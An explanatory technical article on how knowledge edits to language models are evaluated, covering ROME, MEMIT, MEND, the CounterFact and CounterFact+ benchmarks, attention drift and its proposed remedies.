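# Locality, Specificity and Ripple-Effect Tests: How Far Model Edits Spread, and Whether the Tests Work for Steering and Fine-Tuning

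## Knowledge editing and the scores used to check it

Knowledge editing means changing a single fact that a language model states, without retraining the model from scratch. Some of the facts a model learns are wrong, and others go out of date after its training text ends, but retraining a large model for every correction costs too much. Editing methods instead alter part of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or put the correction into the prompt. An edit can fail to change the answers to questions that depend on the new fact, or it can change the answers to unrelated questions. Researchers therefore check edits with sets of test questions, and they have begun to use similar tests on methods that change a model's behavior.

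### Facts as triples

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" becomes (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), uses the notation (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris → Rome) for an edit that moves the tower to Rome. Below, o is the old object and o′ the new one. To query the model, a researcher turns the subject and relation into a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and reads the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

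The example is deliberately false, as many test edits are. If the model already rated the new answer as likely, a weak edit would be enough to push its probability above that of the original answer. For this reason, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses false facts that had low scores before the edit.

### How the editing methods work

**Fine-tuning** is the simplest method. The researcher trains the model further on the one sentence until "Rome" becomes the most likely continuation. The training objective includes nothing about the Louvre, so the weights move in whatever direction makes "Rome" more probable. Some versions limit how far any weight can move. Others penalize changes in the model's output on other text, which can make the edit itself less likely to succeed. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021)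 found that such a penalty cut edit success on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 80% to 36%.

**MEND**, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed instead, trains a small second network to reshape the fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which training would push the weights). For one layer and one token, the gradient is a matrix of d × d numbers, too many for a second network to handle when d is around 10,000. But that matrix is always the product of two vectors of length d: the layer's input u and an error signal δ. The editor network takes u and δ and returns adjusted versions ũ and δ̃, and the edit is

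W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where W is the layer's weight matrix and α a learned step size. The editor learns from many practice edits. Its training loss has one term for how improbable the new answer remains on a rephrased question, and another for how much the model's output shifts on a randomly drawn question. So MEND learns locality from examples, and the protection is only as good as the examples. A random question about Lionel Messi's football club does little to shield the Louvre. In a recent application to medical image-and-text models, *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), the penalty covered three unrelated inputs per edit.

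**ROME** (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues, solves for the weight change directly. To find where the model recalls a fact, they first scrambled the subject's name with noise, then restored internal states one at a time and watched which restorations brought the right answer back. The states that mattered most were those of the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats the second weight matrix of such a layer as a lookup table that takes in a vector representing the subject (the key) and returns a vector carrying what the model recalls about the subject (the value). The edit takes three steps.

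1. Find the key. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the activations at the last token. Call the result k′.
2. Find the value. Search for an output vector v′ that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty holds the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower stays a tower.
3. Rewrite the table so that k′ now returns v′, while everything else moves as little as possible.

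The third step is a constrained least-squares problem:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk′ = v′

Here K and V collect the keys and values that the layer already stores, and Ŵ is the edited matrix. The constraint forces the new fact in, and the quantity to minimize is the error on the old ones. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ

where C = KKᵀ, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, and Λ is a vector proportional to v′ − Wk′, the gap between the wanted output and the old one. It follows that the output for any other key k shifts by Λ multiplied by the single number k′ᵀC⁻¹k, which measures how far the two keys overlap. A subject whose key has no overlap with the Eiffel Tower's stays put. If the Louvre's key overlaps with it, the Louvre gets a share of the push towards Rome.

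**MEMIT**, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends the idea to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write the objective behind many methods of this "locate-then-edit" family as

minimize over Δ: Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

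Δ is the weight change. The first sum runs over the facts to edit, and it is small when each edited subject's key kᵢ returns its new target mᵢ. The second sum runs over background keys kⱼ, sampled from ordinary text, and it grows when the weight change alters what those keys return. λ controls how heavily the objective penalizes those changes. In the MEMIT experiments, raising λ increased specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and performance on rephrased prompts.

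According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two objectives is that ROME imposes the new fact as a strict equality, while MEMIT only minimizes the error on it. Consistent with this, the MEMIT paper reports that with few edits, ROME generalizes better to rephrased prompts but has slightly lower specificity. It also reports that ROME deteriorates from about 32 edits onward, and that at 10,000 edits on GPT-J, ROME got half of them right, compared with 98.9% for MEMIT.

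Both methods compute the key from the subject's name alone and use the relation only to compute the value. A question about the tower's architect therefore triggers the same altered entry as a question about its city. This is one plausible way an edit could affect other facts about the same subject.

**In-context editing** puts the new fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt often includes a few worked examples of how to use a new fact, and the effect lasts as long as the text stays there. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, IKE. IKE gave the new answer every time on GPT-J and Meta's LLaMA-2, but only 61.8% of the time on LLaMA-3. On GPT-J, it also answered 59% of logically related questions correctly, compared with 16% for ROME.

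### What the scores measure

Four scores recur in nearly all of this work. The table gives test prompts for each from the Eiffel Tower edit.

| Score | Test prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Rome |
| Paraphrase score | "Which city should I visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" | Rome |
| Locality, similar subject | "The Louvre is in the city of" | Paris |
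| Locality, same subject | "The main building material of the Eiffel Tower is" | Iron |
| Propagation | "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" | Italy |

*Efficacy* is the share of edits that work on the prompt used to make them. In the lenient version, an edit succeeds if P′(o′) > P′(o), meaning that the edited model gives the new answer, "Rome", a higher probability than the old one, "Paris". The strict version requires "Rome" to be the model's top answer. The *paraphrase score* applies the same rule to rewordings of the prompt. Some papers call it generality or generalization.

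*Locality*, or specificity, has at least three definitions in use.

- The neighborhood score of Meng and colleagues takes other subjects for which the old object is true, such as the Louvre, and counts the share of prompts on which P′(o) > P′(o′). "Paris" must still beat "Rome".
- Pan and colleagues count the share of outside prompts on which the model's top answer is the same before and after the edit, whether or not it was correct.
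- Mitchell and colleagues define locality by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They average it over unrelated prompts, and a lower figure is better.

These definitions can give different results for the same edit. Liu and colleagues argue that scores based on a fixed correct answer often fail to detect real changes.

*Propagation* is the share of entailed facts, meaning facts that must change if the edit is true, on which the edited model gives the new answer. Pan and colleagues use "portability" for a broader score that includes questions that rename the subject ("the Iron Lady" for the Eiffel Tower). These questions are closer to paraphrases than to consequences, so a high portability score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has drawn any inference.

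Many papers also check text that the model generates freely. The most common score, fluency, drops when the model repeats itself. Another score, consistency, compares the model's text about the subject with reference texts about things that share the new property. These scores can show damage that isn't visible in one-word answers. After 10,000 edits by fine-tuning, GPT-J gave the new answer in 99.4% of cases and did well on paraphrases, but Meng and colleagues report that its text generation failed completely.

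### Where the scores came from

An early set of these scores appears in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021). They trained a network, KnowledgeEditor, to predict weight changes, and judged it by success rate, accuracy on rephrased inputs, accuracy on retained facts, and overall loss of performance. On a fact-checking task it scored 98.8% for success, 82.7% for rephrased inputs and 98.1% for retained facts. Mitchell and colleagues then used the terms reliability, generality and locality. They reported a single "edit success" figure for the first two and measured locality by "drawdown", the drop in the model's performance on other data.

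Both teams used zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a dataset that Levy, Seo and colleagues built for a different purpose, extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017). They turned each relation into a question. For example, "place of birth" became "Where was XXX born?", as *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2018) describes. For editing, researchers took a question and a new answer from this dataset, added machine-generated rewordings, and drew an independent question to test locality.

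Unrelated questions drawn at random turned out to be a weak test. Meng and colleagues ran seven editors on 10,000 zsRE records with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The unedited model answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, and the edited models answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly. They concluded that the score is not sensitive enough to detect much of the damage, because a question drawn at random from a large pool of facts is unlikely to be closely related to the edited fact. So they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false edits that come with prompts about similar subjects.

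KnowledgeEditor's results show how much a locality score depends on the questions used to measure it. In the original paper, models edited with KnowledgeEditor retained 98.1% of facts, whereas its neighborhood score on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL was 30.9%. The models and edits also differed, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to check which facts a locality score covers before trusting it.

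### Spreading too little and spreading too much

The CounterFact results on GPT-2 XL show both ways in which an edit can fail. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
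| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Edits made with capped fine-tuning spread too little. The model gives the new answer to the exact prompt but loses it on half of the rewordings. With MEND trained on CounterFact, the model answers paraphrases almost perfectly but gets nearly every neighboring subject wrong, because the edit spreads too far. All five editors have excellent efficacy scores, so efficacy alone doesn't reveal either problem.

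The same failures appear in generated text. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After capped fine-tuning, the model still described him in another prompt as the discoverer of radium. When they used MEND instead, the model gave medicine as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, although the edit was only about Curie. Mitchell and colleagues give a similar example. After they corrected the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice president.

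ROME scores well in this table partly because the table tests it with neighborhood prompts, which change the subject and keep the relation. Pan and colleagues instead asked about other attributes of the edited subject, and on GPT-J ROME kept only 37.4% of those answers unchanged.

### Why locality means nothing without efficacy

An edit that leaves the weights unchanged has perfect locality, because no answer changes and any score that compares the model before and after the edit is 100%. Its neighborhood score is the same as the original model's, which is why the unedited model has the best neighborhood score in the table above.

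A method can score well on specificity because it barely changes the model. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits at once with MEND, its specificity on GPT-J was 83.0%, well above MEMIT's 73.7%. But its efficacy was only 15.7%, compared with 15.2% for the unedited model, so MEND had left the model almost unchanged. Pan and colleagues found the same problem with Knowledge Neurons, a method that edits individual units of the network. On LLaMA-3, it preserved more than 80% of answers outside the edit's scope but produced the new answer only 17.1% of the time, less often than the unedited model did. They marked its locality results as invalid.

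The usual safeguard is to report the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, which is low if any one of them is low. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 30.5 on this measure, and ROME scores 89.2. The harmonic mean does not help much with a method that works only some of the time. Suppose half of a method's edits fail and change no answers outside their scope, while the other half succeed but preserve only 60% of those answers. The method's average locality is then 80%. Measuring locality only over the successful edits would avoid this inflation and give 60%.

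### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

Some work, including the RippleEdits benchmark, uses "ripple effects" to mean the consequences that should follow from an edit. For example, if an edit puts a tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. Other papers use the phrase for damage to facts that the edit should have left alone, so more rippling is desirable only under the first definition. Calling the wanted changes "propagation" and the unwanted ones "spillover" avoids the confusion.

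### Steering and behavioral fine-tuning

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without changing its weights. At a chosen layer, the researcher adds a vector v, scaled by a number α, to the activations h, so the next layer receives h + αv. The vector represents a behavior, such as flattering the user. Researchers often compute it by averaging the activations on texts that show the behavior and subtracting the average on texts that do not. A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α weakens it. The effect stops when the researcher stops adding the vector.

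Behavioral fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the desired disposition or by rewarding responses that show it. The procedure can be the same as for fine-tuning a fact, but the target is a tendency that should appear across many situations, so there is no single correct answer to check.

For steering and fine-tuning, efficacy is the share of responses that show the intended behavior. Locality is the stability of control behaviors, which are similar to the target behavior but should not change. For example, a model trained to flatter less should still agree with a user who is right. Propagation is harder to test. If an edit places a tower in Rome, we know from geography that the model should also place it in Italy, but no reference work lists which other dispositions should change in a model that flatters less.

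## Neighborhood prompts with and without the edited fact in view

The neighborhood scores reported so far come from CounterFact, whose test prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put a statement of the edit before the same prompts, and ROME's score on GPT-2 XL dropped from 76% to 14%. Later studies looked for the cause inside edited models, and researchers disagree about whether the drop comes from a flaw in the editing methods or from the way those methods work.

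### How CounterFact builds and scores a neighborhood prompt

Each CounterFact record contains one false fact, two paraphrase prompts, ten neighborhood prompts and a few openings for the model to continue in free text. Meng and colleagues would build the neighborhood prompts for the Eiffel Tower edit as follows.

1. Start from a true fact, (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), in ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with hand-written sentence templates for each relation.
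2. Draw the false object from other facts with the same relation, so that one city replaces another.
3. Search Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects that have the same relation and the old object. For Paris, the search might return the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.
4. Insert those subjects into the templates for the relation and sample ten of the resulting prompts, such as "The Louvre is in the city of".

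Meng and colleagues expected such subjects to lie close to the edited one in the model's internal representations, and so to be more exposed to the edit than random subjects. The neighbors need not resemble the edited subject in any other way. In one record, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The ten neighborhood prompts are about a bank, an airline, two football clubs, the Turkish Red Crescent and other organizations based in Ankara, but none is about another university. Two of the prompts are about the same bank in different wordings, so the ten prompts cover nine subjects.

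A prompt passes if "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome" after the edit. If the edited model continues "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Paris" 4% of the time and "Rome" 1% of the time, the prompt passes even if a third city is more likely than either. This is one reason later critics consider the rule too lenient. Meng and colleagues also report the neighborhood magnitude, the average of P′(o) − P′(o′), which is 3 percentage points in this example. It is negative when the new answer is more probable on average.

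The unedited model also fails some prompts, because it hasn't learned every fact. An editor's score should therefore be compared with the unedited model's score, not with 100%.

### What the original results showed

The GPT-2 XL results in the previous section come from 7,500 CounterFact records. Meng and colleagues also tested GPT-J on 2,000 records. The scores below are percentages, and the magnitudes are percentage points.

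| Method on GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood score | Neighborhood magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | −50.7 |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 6.8 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | −6.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 5.2 |

Fine-tuning on one sentence made the model give the new answer for almost all neighborhood prompts. On average, the new, wrong answer was more probable than the right one by 50.7 percentage points. As on GPT-2 XL, capped fine-tuning failed on about half of the rewordings, and MEND did poorly on both tests.

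Meng and colleagues concluded that there was a trade-off between generalization and specificity, and that of the editors they tested, only ROME avoided it. They also took the result as evidence about where a model stores facts. When they applied ROME at different layers and token positions of GPT-2 XL, both generalization and specificity peaked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where their tracing experiments had already suggested the model recalls facts about the subject.

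Capped fine-tuning and ROME have almost the same neighborhood score on GPT-J, and the difference of 0.3 points is well within the margin of error. ROME's advantage over capped fine-tuning on GPT-J comes entirely from paraphrases. Meng and colleagues chose the settings for the fine-tuning baselines using a sample of 50 records. For the uncapped version, they fine-tuned a single layer, layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. Other versions of fine-tuning might do better or worse than the ones in the table.

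### CounterFact+ puts the edit in front of the question

An edited model in use will often discuss the edited subject and its neighbors in the same text. For example, a travel guide may mention the Eiffel Tower and then the Louvre. CounterFact doesn't test this situation, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found problems with it by trying prompts by hand. They used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). If a prompt mentioned the Louvre before the words "Obama was born in", the edited model continued with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". They called these edits "loud facts".

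Their benchmark, CounterFact+, keeps CounterFact's neighborhood prompts but states the edit before each one. For the Eiffel Tower edit, a prompt would read "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome. The Louvre is in the city of". The right answer is still "Paris". They call the benchmark dynamic because each prompt's wording depends on the edit being tested.

They tested ROME and capped fine-tuning on GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEMIT on the two larger models. Every test, including those with MEMIT, used a single edit. The neighborhood scores, in percent, were as follows.

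| Model | Method | Plain prompt | With the edit statement in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | No edit | 75 | 46 |
| | Capped fine-tuning | 52 | 21 |
| | ROME | 72 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 78 | 52 |
| | Capped fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 83 | 63 |
| | Capped fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

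The ranking of the methods reverses when the edit statement is placed before the prompt. On plain prompts, ROME or MEMIT scores best for every model, although ROME only ties with capped fine-tuning on GPT-J. With the edit statement added, capped fine-tuning scores best on all three models. It still fails to produce the new fact on about half of the rewordings, so its higher specificity doesn't make it the better editor. But ROME no longer combines good generalization with good specificity once the edited subject is in the prompt.

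Scores with the prefix are higher on larger models. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that specificity improves with size. They don't conclude that the problem would disappear in a very large model, because the unedited models improve as well.

### A measure that covers every possible next word

The neighborhood score compares two answers, so it would miss the boost to "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares the model's whole distribution over next words before and after the edit. They call it neighborhood KL divergence:

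NKL = Σ_w P(w) log( P(w) / P′(w) )

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, where P is the unedited model's distribution for a neighborhood prompt and P′ is the edited model's. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the edited model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the unedited model. The final score is the average of this sum over all neighborhood prompts.

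On GPT-2 XL, prepending the edit statement increased the divergence about 22-fold for ROME (from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵) and about 31-fold for MEMIT, but only 1.3-fold for capped fine-tuning. On GPT-J, the increases were about 5-fold for ROME, 11-fold for MEMIT and 1.6-fold for capped fine-tuning. MEMIT's divergence started very low, and on GPT-2 XL it was still slightly lower than that of capped fine-tuning with the prefix. Capped fine-tuning is therefore the best method on that model by relative increase, but not by divergence with the prefix.

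The published values are too small to be the sum in the formula. Pinsker's inequality limits how far probabilities can differ at a given divergence. At an average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, the gap between the old and new answers could move by less than one percentage point. But ROME moved this gap by 46 points, from +8 to −38, according to the neighborhood magnitudes for the same prompts. The calculation probably averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of adding them up. If so, multiplying by the vocabulary size would give a divergence of about 1.7 for ROME. Comparisons between methods would still hold, but the published values shouldn't be compared with KL divergences from other work.

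### Is the unedited model with the same prefix the right baseline?

The unedited models also do worse when the edit statement comes before the prompt. GPT-J drops from 83% to 63%. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that this may be recency bias, a model's tendency to repeat words it has just read. The edit statement ends with "Rome", and the question after it asks for a city.

With the prefix, unedited GPT-J passes fewer prompts, but the right answer's average lead over the wrong one rises from 7 to 11 points. The prefix may indicate what kind of answer is expected. The model would then put more probability on cities in general, which would widen the lead on prompts where it already favors the right one.

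To isolate the effect of changing the weights, we should compare the edited model with an unedited model that reads the same text. On this comparison, ROME is 30 points worse on GPT-J and 38 points worse on GPT-2 XL. MEMIT is 23 and 20 points worse on the two models, respectively, and capped fine-tuning is 9 and 14 points worse. The editors cause additional spillover, but less than the raw drops in score suggest. For example, adding the prefix lowered ROME's score on GPT-J by 46 points, but it also lowered the unedited model's score by 20.

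This baseline is still imperfect because the edited fact contradicts what the unedited model learned in training but matches what the edited model would output. The two models may process the sentence differently for that reason alone. A useful additional control would be to give the unedited model a true statement with the same object, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", and then ask about the Louvre. The prompt would still contain "Rome" but would not conflict with what the model learned in training.

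Putting the edit statement in an unedited model's prompt is in effect an in-context edit, so the 20-point fall in unedited GPT-J is the spillover from that edit. Comparing against this lower score shows how much more damage the weight edit does. The unedited model's score on plain prompts is the better baseline for measuring how many neighboring facts the model still gets right once the edited subject comes up. Against that baseline, ROME takes GPT-J from 83% to 33%.

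A test prompt that mentions the edited subject but not the new object avoids much of this difficulty, because it contains no "Rome" for the model to repeat. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*.

### The failure without the new answer in the prompt

Wang and colleagues combined records from CounterFact and a second set of false edits, for a total of 1,683 facts. They used two tests that mention the edited subject. The "Distract Neighborhood" test has the same form as CounterFact+. The "Relation" test asks about another attribute of the edited subject, with prompts such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is", and the model passes if the true answer stays more probable than the edit's new object. In their example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, and the model fails by giving its color as "New York".

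Some attributes of the subject could reasonably change with the edit. If an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen, a model might sensibly move his birthplace to Canada too, but his gender should stay the same. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove test questions that were related to the edit in this way. This makes the test fairer, but also dependent on GPT-4's judgment of what is related.

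GPT-J passed 79.7% of the same-subject questions before editing and 11.9% after ROME edits. After the edits, the average probability on these questions was 48.4% for the new object and 3.3% for the true answer. Recency bias can't explain this result, because the new object doesn't appear in the prompt. On the neighborhood test with the edit in front, the unedited model scored 62.0% and ROME scored 30.4%, close to the CounterFact+ results. On the ordinary neighborhood prompts, ROME scored only about two points below the unedited model.

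Wang and colleagues call this collapse "specificity failure" and found it with other editors too. On GPT-J, MEMIT passed 25.8% of same-subject questions, and PMET, a later method based on MEMIT, passed 27.7%. Of two methods of a different kind, MEND passed 24.5%, and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory alongside the original weights, passed 25.2%.

Meng and colleagues had already noticed a related problem in generated text, which they called "essence drift". After they used ROME to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL sometimes described the game as something used with Microsoft Office. The edit had changed the developer but also partly erased the fact that the subject was a game. They noted that this drift is easier to see in text than to measure.

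### Attention fixed on the edited subject

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. When the model predicts the next word, each attention head assigns the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, then collects information from each token in proportion to its weight. If a head puts most of its weight on "Eiffel Tower", it has little left for "Louvre".

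ROME changes the vector a feed-forward layer produces at the last token of the subject's name. Attention heads in later layers read that vector when they predict the answer. Wang and colleagues argue that the edited vector attracts too much attention, so the model answers with the new object even when the question is about something else. They call this "attention drift" and support the explanation with three kinds of evidence.

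First, they looked for the parts of the network that carry the error. They ran the edited GPT-J on a test prompt, saved the outputs of its modules, and copied some of those outputs into the unedited model as it processed the same prompt. Copying six layers of attention outputs lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 3.74%, and copying six layers of feed-forward outputs lowered it by up to 4.59%. The full edit lowered it by 5.26%. The feed-forward result was expected, since ROME changes feed-forward weights. The attention result pointed to the middle and upper layers at the last token of the prompt, well after the edited layer.

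They measured how much the attention weights changed in each test case and correlated this with the probability of the wrong answer. The correlation was 0.49 for neighborhood questions with the edited fact in front and 0.62 for same-subject questions. For the size of the edited hidden state, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.31. The largest change in any single head's attention to the subject was a better predictor than the total change over all heads, which suggests that a few heads cause most of the errors.

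The most convincing evidence comes from an intervention, because the correlations alone couldn't rule out that drift and failure have a common cause. Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with its edited feed-forward weights in place, but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model for the same prompt. This cut the probability of the wrong answer by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other, and raised the probability of the right answer by 28.6% and 739.2%.

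Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to the way ROME searches for its new value vector. The search rewards any vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. A vector can do this by encoding the new city properly, or by being so prominent that later heads attend to it whatever the question. The objective doesn't penalize the second solution as long as the output is right and the model's description of the subject stays about the same.

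To test this, they made 100 edits to GPT-2 XL with a version of ROME whose search could not use changes in attention weights to improve the result. About half of the facts still reached a probability above 95%. For this easier half, the modified method changed the answer every time. It passed 40.3% of neighborhood questions when the edited fact was placed before them, compared with 16.0% for ordinary ROME and 56.0% for the unedited model. For the harder half, edit success fell from 98.4% to 71.4% with the modified method. Ordinary ROME also caused more spillover on these harder facts, passing 9.0% of the questions.

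### Penalizing the excess attention

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for the new value vector. Write L(z) for ROME's original objective, where z is a candidate vector. The new search minimizes

L(z) + γ Σ_l Σ_{h ∈ H_l} KL( A_{l,h} ‖ A′_{l,h} )

Here A is the attention from the last token to the earlier ones in head h of layer l in the unedited model, and A′ is the same quantity with the candidate vector in place. The penalty applies only to the heads in H_l, which attend to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty.

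The table gives the results for ROME on three models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Version | Paraphrase | Neighborhood, plain | Neighborhood, edit in front | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | No edit | 17.7 | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| | ROME | 99.6 | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| | ROME with SADR | 96.4 | 80.9 | 49.4 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | No edit | 9.5 | 87.2 | 64.3 | 92.7 |
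| | ROME | 99.5 | 82.2 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| | ROME with SADR | 96.9 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | No edit | 17.6 | 80.6 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
| | ROME | 98.8 | 72.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| | ROME with SADR | 96.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 34.9 |

GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, has the lowest score when the edited fact precedes the prompt, so a larger model doesn't necessarily do better. The penalty improves the score on all three. On GPT-J, it recovers about 60% of what ROME lost relative to the unedited model with the same prefix. The result was similar in a run on all 21,919 CounterFact records, where the penalty raised the score from 29.4% to 48.6%.

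Same-subject questions improve much less. On GPT-J, the penalty recovers about a quarter of the loss, and the model still fails more than 70% of the questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. If so, correcting the attention can't be enough, because the heads would still read a vector that lacks the tower's color.

The edit also weakens more than the paraphrase scores suggest. On GPT-J, the paraphrase score falls by only three points, but the average probability of the new answer on rephrased prompts falls from 77% to 54%. The new answer is still more probable than the old one in most cases, but by a smaller margin. That difference matters to anyone who wants the model to state the new fact reliably in generated text.

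### Is over-attention the way edits work?

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, give over-attention a larger role. ROME and MEMIT change only one layer or a few neighboring layers. Other research suggests that models can retrieve the same fact through several pathways, so it is unclear why such an edit should be enough to replace the fact. Holmov and colleagues argue that the original fact remains in the network but no longer reaches the output, because the edited layer sends out such a strong signal that later attention heads give it more weight.

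If every edit relies on this effect, different edits should depend on some of the same weights. To test this, Holmov and colleagues trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix Ŵ. Multiplying the two entry by entry (Ŵ ⊙ K) sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest at their edited values. They trained the mask to make the original answer more probable than the new one, remove no more than about 10% of the weights, and keep the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model.

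For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits in one batch, trained the mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on a different batch of 1,000. They repeated this for each model. The table gives the share of edits that the mask reversed, making the original answer more probable than the new one again.

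| Editor | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The unseen edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so Holmov and colleagues also tested the ROME masks on ten new relations. The masks reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2. A mask that had only memorized individual facts, or a few types of fact, would have reversed far fewer.

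Only 18% of the weights the mask removes from GPT-2 XL are among those that ROME changed most, so the mask does more than undo the largest changes. When Holmov and colleagues instead removed the most-changed weights first, they had to remove about 30% of the layer to reverse more than 90% of the edits.

They then measured how much each layer contributes to the final answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer ROME edited contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally contributes to the original one, and attention's contributions rose sharply in the layers that followed. In LLaMA-3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, and the attention spike came later, in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the excess attention in both models, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit. When they kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits, the success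 rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that over-attention is necessary for the edits to work.

### What the two explanations imply for locality

If attention drift is a side effect, locality and efficacy are separate properties, and a better editing objective could improve one without giving up the other. SADR would then be a first step, and its remaining failures would be engineering problems.

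If over-attention is the mechanism, an edit works by making the subject's token dominate whatever text it appears in. That would explain why ROME looks precise on ordinary neighborhood prompts. "The Louvre is in the city of" doesn't contain the edited subject, the Eiffel Tower, so the model has no strong signal to attend to and the edit is mostly inactive. The signal appears when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. The spillover in CounterFact+ would then come from the same process that makes the edit succeed, and any method that weakens one should tend to weaken the other. This is an inference from the mechanism, because Holmov and colleagues tested whether original facts return and did not run neighborhood prompts.

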